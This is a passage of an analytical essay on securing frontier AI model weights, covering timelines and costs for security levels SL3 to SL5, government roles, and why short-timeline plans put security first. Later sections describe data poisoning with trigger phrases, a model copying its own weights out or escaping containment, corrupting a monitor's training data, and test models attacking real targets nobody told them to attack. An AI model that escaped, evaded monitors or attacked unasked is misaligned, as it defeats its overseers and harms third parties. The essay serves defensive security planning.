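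### Different answers for different goals

The answer to whether developers can finish by 2029 depends on how much they try to protect:

| Goal | If work starts in December 2026 | If it starts in December 2027 | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | June to December 2027 | June to December 2028 | Introducing the controls everywhere |
| SL4 for internal models | Around the end of 2028 | Around the end of 2029 | Isolation and new hardware |
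| SL5 at one site, with available chips | December 2028 to December 2029 | December 2029 to December 2030 | The building |
| SL5 at one site, with chips that meet the draft | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 | Mid-2030 to mid-2032 | Chip design |
| SL5 across a company | December 2031 or later | December 2032 or later | Research, rebuilding and new working habits |

SL3 is clearly achievable, and a company that hasn't reached it by the end of 2028 will probably have chosen not to.

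The date for SL4 is rougher because it rests on the assumption that SL4 takes about a year longer than SL3. Nevo and colleagues generally recommend finishing one level before investing in the next, but suggest starting the slow parts of higher levels early if time is short. A company that waited to finish SL3 before ordering equipment for SL4 could lose much of 2027.

The end-of-2028 date for SL4 also applies only to models that staff use. For models that serve the public, Rinberg and colleagues designed their answer-checking scheme mainly to take a developer from SL3 to SL4. The scheme is meant to make a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Theft from a very large service would be at the short end of that range, as the earlier figures showed.

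A company is unlikely to reach SL5 at one site by the end of 2028, because the schedule would leave almost no room for anything to go wrong. By the end of 2029 it may be about as likely as not, if the company starts now and already has a suitable site. These are the odds of having the listed measures in place, not of the site withstanding an OC5 operation. They assume chips like Rubin, which have gaps that guards and shielding would have to cover.

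A site that only runs finished models is the safer choice for the first attempt. Nevo proposes this for the pilot sites, which would not support pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). Developers could then use the pilots as "emergency" facilities for models that they discover, after training, to be dangerous. That would be too late to protect copies made during training, but the sites could protect later versions and the work done with them.

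However, relying on one secure site makes sabotage more attractive. According to TIME, Gladstone describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The company could keep an encrypted backup of the weights elsewhere, but it would have nowhere equally secure to run the model. A second site would solve this but roughly double the cost, and it would probably not be ready until after 2029.

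Reaching SL5 across a whole company by 2029 is not realistic. The protection would have to cover training, research and the service that customers use, and RAND considered that service the hardest part to secure. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5.

Protecting research ideas would take even longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top security levels to require isolated offices and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, with some measures needing years of preparation. Even in Dean's fast scenario, the leading American company doesn't secure its ideas until 2028, after cutting the number of people with broad access to about 100. Dean says stealing ideas needs about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, though his own figures of 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month give a ratio of two billion.

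### Slower research

Isolation would slow a company down even if everything were ready on time. Rosen expected stronger security to make companies slower and less competitive, at a real economic cost. udn's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language summary of the Financial Times report, quotes her at more length than the English summaries do. Rosen is now research director at IAPS, which argues for stronger data centre security, so she had little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

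RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Thiergart firmly supports SL5, but said that the extreme separation of information typical of government programmes would be prohibitive for AI companies. She also thought it would be extremely hard to get engineers to move to remote data centres.

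Whether SL5 is worthwhile can depend on how much it slows research. Suppose that a company is six months ahead of a rival state, that a theft would wipe out this lead, and that the chance of theft over two years is 60 percent without SL5 and 15 percent with it. On average, SL5 then saves 2.7 months of the lead. If it slows research by 10 percent, the company loses 2.4 months over the same two years, so SL5 is slightly worthwhile. If it slows research by 20 percent, the company loses 4.8 months and would keep more of its lead without SL5.

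The example counts only one theft and leaves out any harm the thief could do with the model besides catching up, so it understates SL5's value. But it shows why a company should isolate its few most important models and let most researchers work elsewhere. Slowing a quarter of the company's research by 20 percent sets the company back about as much as slowing all of it by 5 percent, as long as the rest doesn't have to wait for that quarter.

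The Task Force and Nevo try to avoid most of the disruption by preparing for SL5 without putting it into effect. A company can build the site, order the hardware and vet the custodians while everyone else works as before. This is the strongest argument for starting now, because the company pays for the preparation but its work doesn't slow down until SL5 takes effect.

The company has to start switching about six months before it needs the protection. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If a company had them in mid-2028, it would have to start switching around the start of 2028, when a facility begun now would probably not be ready. Switching would also slow its research just when a competitor might overtake it. A company that paid for the option might therefore not use it in time.

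### Screening data for attacks

An isolated company still has to bring in training data, code and documents from outside. An attacker can plant text that trains a model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears, or instructions that override a model's rules. Thiergart and colleagues want every incoming file, including images, audio and video, to wait in a separate staging area until automated detectors have checked it. People would review all or a sample of what the detectors flag.

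The staging area is easy to build, but nobody has detectors good enough to make it reliable. According to the draft, the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and a solution needs research breakthroughs. The draft therefore requires companies to invest in research, but that research may not produce a solution by 2029.

Human review can't fill the gap either. If a company brings in a billion documents and the detectors wrongly flag one in 10,000, reviewers would have 100,000 harmless documents to read. At five minutes each, that would take more than 8,000 hours. Reviewing only a sample would save time, but it wouldn't catch malicious documents that the detectors missed.

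This problem is less serious if the goal is only to prevent theft of the weights. A model with a hidden instruction to leak its weights would still have to send them through the capped connection. But the cap wouldn't stop a poisoned model from writing faulty code or giving bad research advice. Thiergart and colleagues let a company choose different building requirements depending on whether it worries only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen ideas. Protecting only the weights and keys is much more realistic for 2029.

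Version 0.1 also covers only part of the eventual standard. Later versions will build on the Pentagon's Impact Level 6, an existing set of requirements for classified cloud services, and add controls that companies can introduce faster. A company that starts now may have to redo some work when the details change, but it would probably lose more time by waiting for the final version before it starts building.

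### AI as attacker and defender

SL5 could also become harder to reach while companies are working on it. In May 2025, Thiergart mentioned that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system most servers use. By 2026, attackers could turn a newly discovered flaw into a working exploit within hours, and models in the UK AI Security Institute's test attacked real targets that nobody had told them to attack.

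These changes probably help weaker attackers most. If AI could do the work of 90 professionals, a crime syndicate with ten professionals could run something close to a state's standard operation, though without the state's spies and wiretaps. A company that completes RAND's 2026 list of SL3 controls in December 2027 might still not be safe from the criminals SL3 is meant to stop. An OC5 operation gains less from AI that finds software flaws because it already knows of many, but AI could let it attack more targets at once.

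AI also lets defenders check far more code than people could. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need more than 500 years of full-time work to review one billion lines. Nevo wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to expand its work on tools that automatically rewrite insecure software and prove that programs behave as specified. Such tools could remove whole classes of flaws instead of fixing them one at a time.

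Nevo nonetheless worries that attackers will benefit sooner, because defenders have to test and approve a new tool before introducing it on critical systems. But defenders can see their own code and delete what they don't need. A small enclave that runs only a few approved programs benefits most, because AI might be able to check all of them thoroughly.

Faster software work hardly changes the finish date. AI can write firmware, review designs and prepare vetting files, but it can't pour concrete, deliver an electrical transformer or interview an applicant's former neighbours. Dean's 12-month estimate depends heavily on AI labour, which would shorten the software tasks much more than construction. The estimate would be easier to believe if the site already existed.

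A hardware cap should remain useful as AI gets better at hacking, but smaller models could weaken it. Dean expects frontier models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink as AI finds more efficient designs. If a 1-terabyte model shrank to 250 gigabytes, copying it under a cap of 10 kilobytes a second would take less than ten months instead of more than three years. The company would have to lower the cap by three-quarters to make copying take as long as before.

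The discoveries behind the NSA's warning about encryption could cause more immediate trouble. Gupta describes software from OpenAI and Anthropic that can break some encryption standards, though the NSA did not specify what the companies had found. The SL5 design relies on encryption to protect links between sites and disks in transit, and to verify signed code and the identity of chips. If any of these depends on an affected standard, the company may have to replace equipment it has just bought.

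Replacing the equipment wouldn't protect data that a state has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now, hoping to read it later. A state that recorded a transfer of weights in 2027 and decrypted it in 2029 would get an old model, but one that might still be dangerous. This is another reason to start with a single site, which rarely has to send its weights anywhere.

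### What governments can add

Rosen argues that companies need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government. The assessments would help a company decide what to protect first, for instance by showing that a foreign service is targeting a particular supplier. Nevo proposes regular and emergency warnings of this kind, and faster security clearances so that staff can read them.

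Government red teams could provide better evidence than any private test. Nevo wants the NSA, the Pentagon's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, break-ins and real employees' credentials. These teams would still have to obey the law, but they would come much closer to an OC5 operation than the firms a company can hire. If their attacks repeatedly failed, the claim to have reached SL5 would finally have serious support.

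The government also has technology that companies lack. Nevo suggests that it help chip companies use anti-tamper technology, some of which it has so far refused to share. Nevo also proposes that the government own the secure data centres, which might make it easier for contractors there to qualify for NSA-certified encryptors and security clearances. The drawback is that a company would then keep its best model in a government-owned building.

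None of this would shorten the schedule as much as help with permits and power. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a certain security level. Faster permits would be particularly useful if a company received them when it committed to a secure design, because a reward after completion can't speed up construction. If a government cut six months from construction, the programme would finish six months earlier, whereas cutting six months from vetting would probably not change the finish date.

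### The case for and against mandates

Neuberger thinks the government should require companies to do more, and competition is a reason to agree with her. If a rule applied to every American developer, a company could invest in security without falling behind its American competitors, though it could still fall behind Chinese ones.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes stricter rules for riskier models. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while the most dangerous would be treated as state secrets and require government-audited data centres and federal vetting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual approach, in which companies would first have to tell the government how they protect their weights, and the government could turn those protections into stricter rules as models improved.

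According to Arnold, opponents of mandates reply that companies already want to prevent both technical disasters and Chinese domination. These opponents would rather combine rapid American innovation with export controls that slow China down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a compromise in which companies must disclose their safety tests and plans but stay free to innovate. Arnold objects that disclosure can't stop spies.

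Companies do want to protect their own property, as the opponents say, but the leading ones are reportedly still at or below SL3, which suggests that this motive isn't strong enough. The opponents' better argument is that the government doesn't yet know what to require at the highest security level. A law that demanded SL5 today would be based on a preliminary draft and would require chips that don't exist. It could also push companies towards installing whatever security measures an auditor can count.

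This argument doesn't apply to SL3, for which RAND has already published a detailed list of controls. A government could require SL3 by the end of 2027 and pay for a pilot SL5 site at the same time. It could wait for test results from that site before deciding whether to require SL5 for the most dangerous models.

Existing rules are much vaguer. The American defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI systems it buys. That gives the Pentagon influence over its suppliers, but the requirements don't cover a model that a company keeps to itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and their physical infrastructure adequately, but it doesn't specify which attackers they should stop. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for standards for high-security data centres, although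 Arnold criticises the plan for favouring light regulation overall.

Waiting for a new law may also push the programme past 2029. If Congress took a year to pass one and companies waited for it before starting on a building, one site would reach SL5 between December 2029 and December 2030. The government could avoid that delay by using money it already has to reserve a site and order electrical equipment in early 2027, while legislators debate what to require.

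## Why short-timeline plans put security first

Several people who expect AI to transform the world before 2030, or who think it likely enough to prepare for, have published plans for what developers should do. Security comes at or near the top of these plans, ahead of much of the research that people usually mean by AI safety. The argument for putting it there has four premises:

1. Transformative AI may arrive before 2030.
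2. A leading state would try to steal it, and would probably succeed against present defences.
3. A theft would undo other safety work. The thief's copy would have no safeguards, the developer would lose the lead that could have paid for caution, and governments could not verify an agreement to slow down.
4. Good security takes years to build, so developers have to start before they are certain of the danger.

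### The published plans

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, defended nearly all of this in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He considered AI that matches human ability a real possibility within three or four years, and expected China to do almost anything to get it once the government understood its importance. He worried most that China would steal a model that could automate AI research, just as that research was about to accelerate. The United States and China would then race ahead without stopping to make their systems safe. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

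In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked what a company should do if it expected human-level AI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He set two minimum requirements. The company has to protect its weights and research ideas at SL4 or higher by the time a model can replace a top researcher. It also has to make sure that the first model to greatly speed up safety research isn't secretly and successfully working against it.

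*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes its case through a scenario in which China steals the leading American model. According to the summary in *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, China stays almost level with the United States, and an arms race follows. The scenario explains how a theft could lead to a race, but it isn't evidence that a theft would do so.

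In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with such agreements. Some rules require inspectors to monitor every running copy of a model. For these, they suggest using strong security to keep the weights in one data centre and watching it closely.

| | AI before 2030 | Theft by a state | What a theft would undo | When to start |
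|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A real possibility by 2027 or 2028 | Easy against the defences of 2024 | The American lead and the model's safeguards | At once, because it takes many years |
| Hobbhahn | Median forecast of 2027 for a model that replaces a top researcher | A serious risk, as is a model copying itself out | Most of the value of other safety work | Years ahead for some measures |
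| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Plausible enough to prepare for | Happens in the scenario | Most of the American lead | Dean's supplement allows 12 months in an emergency |
| Scher and Thiergart | Countries may need an agreement very soon | They plan for states that try to cheat | The ability to monitor every copy | Early |

### What "precondition" can mean

People who call security a precondition for other safety work could mean that the other work fails without it, that the other work is less valuable without it, or only that security has to start first.

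Hobbhahn's post comes close to the strongest claim, describing the default outcome as catastrophic unless developers meet both requirements. A commenter objected that things might still go well without SL4, if only by luck. Hobbhahn agreed that catastrophe was far from certain and said he meant the risk would be higher than humanity should accept.

He was right to concede this, because a lot of safety work keeps some value after a theft. If researchers make a model less inclined to deceive people, the developer still benefits because it continues to run the model. The results of that training are in the weights, so the thief gets them too and would have to remove them deliberately. A government that stole a model would also want to control it and could use published safety methods. A theft does the most damage to safeguards outside the weights, such as filters and monitoring, and to the developer's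 freedom to slow down.

An invented example shows how the value of the two kinds of work can depend on each other. Suppose that a safety programme cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent if nobody steals the model, but only from 40 to 36 percent if someone does. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then:

| Chance of theft | Without the safety programme | With the safety programme |
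|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 32 percent | 26 percent |
| 15 percent | 23 percent | 14 percent |

The programme lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points when security is weak and by about 9 when it is strong. Security also helps more when the programme exists. Each helps on its own, but a company that did only one would be left with much more risk than one that did both.

The premises support two separate claims, that other work is worth less without security and that security has to start earliest. A company can write a new filter in weeks but needs about two years to build a secure facility, so it should start the facility first even if the filter matters more. It doesn't have to move its safety researchers to security, because they wouldn't design the facility or vet custodians.

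### If transformative AI comes later

Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that Aschenbrenner's forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Hobbhahn also takes seriously the possibility that a hardware shortage could slow the process of AI improving AI. He and Aschenbrenner both gave dates around 2027, so their forecasts will soon be testable.

The argument for preparing holds even if the forecasts are wrong. Hobbhahn asks readers only to give such timelines a probability of more than 10 percent. If securing one large site costs an extra $5 billion, and there is a 10 percent chance that the company will need that security before 2030, the expense is worthwhile as long as it would prevent more than $50 billion of harm in that case. That is a low threshold for a technology that could change the balance of power between countries. The site would still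 be useful if transformative AI came in 2033.

Uncertainty about when the danger will arrive is a stronger objection to measures that slow research every day, because the company loses that research time whether or not the danger arrives. This uncertainty is a reason to build the site and vet the custodians now, and to postpone the most disruptive rules.

### How hard states would try

An earlier essay, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, predicted that states would increasingly target developers of human-level AI to gain its military advantages and commercial secrets. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China had not yet understood what was at stake and so wasn't making its greatest effort. He concluded that American security only had to stay ahead of China's current effort, so developers could improve it in stages.

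Such a plan is risky because a state can probably raise its effort faster than a developer can raise its defences. If China needed six months to turn an ordinary operation into a top-priority one, and the developer needed 24 months to respond, the developer would have to start 18 months before China did, and it would probably have no way of knowing when that was.

Even the security these plans call for may not be enough. In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, Asher Brass pointed out that a company at SL4 should expect to lose its weights to an OC5 operation. Hobbhahn thought that developers probably couldn't implement all of RAND's SL5 recommendations within two or three years. A security expert whom Aschenbrenner consulted estimated that China would probably steal the weights if that was its top priority, even after a private crash programme to secure them. The expert thought only something like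 a government project could reduce China's chances to below 10%.

Partial security still helps by reducing the number of possible thieves. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, by a member of Apollo Research's staff, makes this argument on the grounds that the strongest intelligence services would try to guard their copy of the model because they wouldn't want terrorists to have it either. Suppose that 27 weaker groups each have a 5 percent chance of stealing a model, and three strong states each have a 30 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 91 percent. Shutting out the weaker groups completely lowers that chance only to 66 percent, but it lowers the chance that one of the weaker groups steals the model from 75 percent to zero.

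The benefit is smaller if someone then steals the states' copies. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post recalled that hackers once stole the NSA's tools.

### A thief without enough chips

A stolen model is useful only to someone who can run it, and American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that stolen research ideas are worth little without the chips, data and engineers to apply them, whereas a thief can use stolen weights immediately.

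The number of chips a thief needs to run the weights depends on the purpose. A 1-terabyte model fits on four of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, so a state could run 100 copies on about 400. That might be enough to plan cyberattacks or help develop a weapon, and few states would have trouble getting 400 chips. Replacing a company's research staff would take far more. Hobbhahn imagines each leading company having between 10,000 and a million automated researchers by 2028. Giving each of 10,000 researchers its own copy of the model would take 40,000 chips, although in practice one copy can serve many users at once.

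A shortage of chips weakens the argument about losing the lead but has little effect on the argument about misuse. A state with a tenth of the American chips could run roughly a tenth as many automated researchers. It would gradually fall behind again, but it would start near parity instead of years behind. Aschenbrenner also doubts the shortage would last, because he thinks China may be able to build data centres and power plants faster than the United States.

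Export controls and weight security work best together, because chip limits are most effective against a state that has to train its own model, and stealing weights lets a state skip training. Scher and Thiergart note that if strong chip controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, the United States might be able to control the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while. It would then have less need for an international agreement.

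### What a theft does to an agreement

Scher and Thiergart think that countries could probably verify many agreements, even if they needed to do so very soon, given enough political will and access to each other's data centres. They don't limit this to cases where nobody has stolen any weights, so the claim that governments could not verify an agreement after a theft goes further than the evidence.

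Agreements about training would still work fairly well after a theft, because enforcing them doesn't depend on who has a copy of the weights. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They could also limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group could run a model but the groups could not efficiently train a large one together.

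Agreements about how countries *use* models are much more vulnerable to theft. If two governments agreed to run a dangerous model only with certain safeguards, each would need to know about every copy. A few hundred chips in an ordinary building could run a stolen copy without safeguards, and they would be hard to find. Even suspecting that the other side had a secret copy would give a government less reason to keep its own promises.

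Weight security is therefore close to essential for some agreements but only helpful for others. Developers and governments that want limits on training can pursue them without waiting for SL5.

### Rivals only months behind

Security can't preserve a lead that rivals are about to close anyway. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing any weights. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that several Western and perhaps Chinese groups will build human-level AI within a year of the first. If one of them published its weights, as DeepSeek does, anyone could get them without theft.

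The nine weeks may understate the real gap, because they separate two published models and the leading developers also have unpublished models that may be considerably better. DeepSeek's spending is also easy to understate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the $5.6 million the company reported spending on V3 covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

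A short lead could also allow more safety research than its length suggests. Hobbhahn hopes that the first human-level models will compress 100 years of safety research into less than a year. At that speed, nine weeks would be enough for about 17 years' worth of research. If AI made research only three times faster, they would be enough for about six months' worth. How much a short lead helps therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up safety research, which nobody knows yet.

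The developer also has to use the time to improve safety. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that when the other groups caught up, either it would have to be safe for them to have such models or someone would have to stop them, and that only strong intervention by the American government could do that. A company that spent its nine weeks building an even more powerful model would have gained little for safety.

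Thiergart gives a different reason for security if China catches up. Once AI starts to automate AI research, two countries with equally advanced AI have a strong incentive to sabotage each other, because even a short interruption could leave the victim permanently behind. A cap on outgoing data would do nothing to prevent such sabotage.

### Leaked ideas and copied outputs

A rival can also catch up by stealing the ideas behind a model. Aschenbrenner thought these ideas needed strong protection years before the weights did, because companies were already inventing the methods for future models. He estimated that keeping them secret could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power.

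In a RAND paper, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole the ideas behind one year's improvements would gain as much as if it had almost three times as many chips. Stealing two years' improvements would be equivalent to having about eight times as many.

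Six of the 44 attack vectors in the RAND report apply only to stealing ideas, such as drawing information out of a researcher in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees and exposed passwords. The main defence is to divide up the research, and at the highest security level some staff might even have to live on site.

Aschenbrenner is more hopeful. Some trading firms protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he thinks only dozens of people at a developer need to know the key details of a given breakthrough. The trading firms' success suggests that developers could keep secrets from ordinary competitors. It is weaker evidence that they could withstand an OC5 operation, because trading firms rarely face a thousand foreign agents.

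Weights are worth protecting even if ideas leak, because a state with stolen ideas still has to train a model, which takes chips and time. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as part of protecting ideas.

Distillation is harder to defend against, because it lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities from its outputs alone. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, take up 4 gigabytes. If outbound traffic were capped at 10 kilobytes a second, an intruder could send out that much in less than five days, while a 1-terabyte weight file would take more than three years. The answers wouldn't reproduce the whole model, but they might be enough to teach another capable model a particular skill.

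The rival benefits most if the answers include the model's written reasoning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, among the innovations that helped DeepSeek. The draft SL5 Standard suggests removing this reasoning before an answer leaves the Weight Enclave, which would make distillation harder as well as save bandwidth.

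The danger also depends on who can use the model. Any customer can collect answers from a public model, so weight security only partly protects its abilities. A rival can distil an internal model only by breaking in or recruiting someone with access. The short-timeline plans mainly concern internal models that could automate research, and weight security protects those much better.

### The price of secrecy

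Strict security makes safety research harder. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, it may slow safety research more than it slows work to make models more capable. Much of the most promising safety work consists of experiments on the strongest available model, and a secure company can't let many people run them. Researchers would wait for approvals, have fewer colleagues to consult, and be unable to take large amounts of data out of the secure network. If security slowed work on capabilities by 10 percent and safety work by 30 percent, the company would do 22 percent less safety research for each step forward in capability.

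The essay's author still supports strict security and accepts its drawbacks as necessary when building something so dangerous. A company can reduce those drawbacks by giving safety researchers priority for access to the secure site. Otherwise, the staff with the most commercial value may get most of the places.

Researchers outside the company could lose access altogether. Hobbhahn expects the most advanced models to be closed to the public, but wants companies to discuss their safety plans in detail with outside experts, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. Evaluators could work inside the secure offices under the same rules as staff. Many tests only involve questioning the model, which doesn't expose the weights. For tests between rival governments, Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing to run only code that both sides have approved, though they warn that existing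 chips may not withstand attacks by the strongest states.

Secrecy can also concentrate power. If one company or government project has the only copy of a very capable model, a few people decide what to do with it. Hobbhahn assumes in his plan that these people are trustworthy enough to use the model for safety research, but he doesn't explain how to ensure that. One commenter on his post instead called for developers to publish their strongest models immediately, arguing that a single selfish owner would be the greatest danger.

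Publishing the weights would be a poor solution because it would give the model to every hostile state and terrorist group, and whoever had the most chips would still benefit most. But the concern about abuse is reasonable. A company can keep the weights secret and still disclose who may order their use, for what purposes, and who checks. Two-person approval does little to prevent abuse if both people report to the same chief executive, so at least one approver for the most consequential uses should answer to someone outside the company.

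*Peter Jordan's quick takes* raises the possibility that better security would make the world less safe. If anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would gain much by training one, so companies would invest less and dangerous AI would arrive later. This is plausible in that extreme case, but the leading companies are reportedly at or below SL3 and still investing enormous sums. The risk of theft evidently doesn't deter them much, so moving to SL4 or SL5 probably wouldn't increase their investment much.

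### Starting before the danger is certain

According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding in RAND's research on advanced AI is that people have to develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. An optimist about AI might reply that models will soon be able to build the defences themselves. Hobbhahn would like to use them this way, and suggests giving security teams access to each new model about three months before customers.

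Faster programming wouldn't solve every security problem, even in software. When a company replaces a popular public tool with its own version, it removes the risk of a corrupt supplier but loses the many users who would have found flaws in the tool. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* expects this disadvantage to last for at least a couple of years, even with help from AI. The company also has to change how its staff work, which takes time because people look for ways around rules that stop them from doing their jobs.

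Inadequate security probably can't be counted on to make a company pause before building something dangerous. Aschenbrenner describes the choice such a company would face: it could carry on and in effect hand the technology to China, or wait for better security and risk losing its lead. A company with close competitors seems likely to carry on. A pause of a year or two would also be far longer than the three months that Hobbhahn assumes a company would accept.

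Starting early may not be enough for the slowest projects. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving supply chains to the United States will take years, "time we may not have". If that is true, new factories won't protect a model that arrives in 2028, however soon construction begins. Thiergart accepts this and wants other security measures to make up for foreign components. A company that takes short timelines seriously should start first on tasks that take one to three years, such as a secure building, and pursue slower ones in case transformative AI arrives later.

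### Containing the model

The plans also use security to contain the model itself, not only to stop people from stealing it. Hobbhahn worries that a model could copy its own weights out of the company. Aschenbrenner calls security the first line of defence against a model that its developers can't control, and thinks they should first test such a model on an isolated cluster. So a developer that doubts a foreign state would seriously try to steal its weights might still want much of the same protection.

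Containment can fail without a foreign spy. For example, a developer might test a model's hacking skills on a supposedly isolated network that someone has left connected to the internet. The model might attack a real company while trying to complete the test, and the developer might find out only when the victim complains.

The three incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026 began with a similar mistake in a test environment, which shows that isolation can fail by accident. The incidents are a poor guide to how often models will misbehave, because tests of hacking skills are more likely to produce attacks than everyday office work is.

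A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who had worked at Google for about four years, criticised RAND's 2024 framework for trying to keep attackers out without considering how to keep a dangerous model in. The two aims overlap, but some measures help with only one of them:

| Measure | Against a state that wants the weights | Against a model that works against its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Slows the theft of the file | Slows the model's escape, but doesn't stop short harmful messages |
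| Running only approved code | Blocks an intruder's programs | Blocks the model's own programs inside the enclave, but not in experiments outside |
| Radio shielding | Stops eavesdroppers | Stops signals that the model sends deliberately |
| Staff vetting | Finds some recruited employees | Does little, since the model has its own access |
| Secrecy about research | Keeps ideas from rivals | Does little, and may exclude useful evaluators |
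| Monitoring the model's reasoning and actions | Does little against a theft of the file | One of the main defences |

If a state needs three years to copy a model, the model may be out of date by then, but delaying a model's own escape by three years helps the developer only if it notices the problem and fixes it in that time. Thiergart thinks that no system could contain a model far more intelligent than people indefinitely, and that containment can only give people time to find a better solution.

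A hostile state could also turn the model against its developer without stealing it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes how an attacker might corrupt the data used to train a monitor, a second AI that checks the powerful model's work. If the powerful model already tended to act harmfully, the faulty monitor would fail to stop it. If it was well behaved, the attacker would also have to change its behaviour, but might find that easier than stealing the weights, because developers are likely to put fewer controls on a model they trust. A developer that had planned only for theft could miss the attack, because no weights would be stolen.
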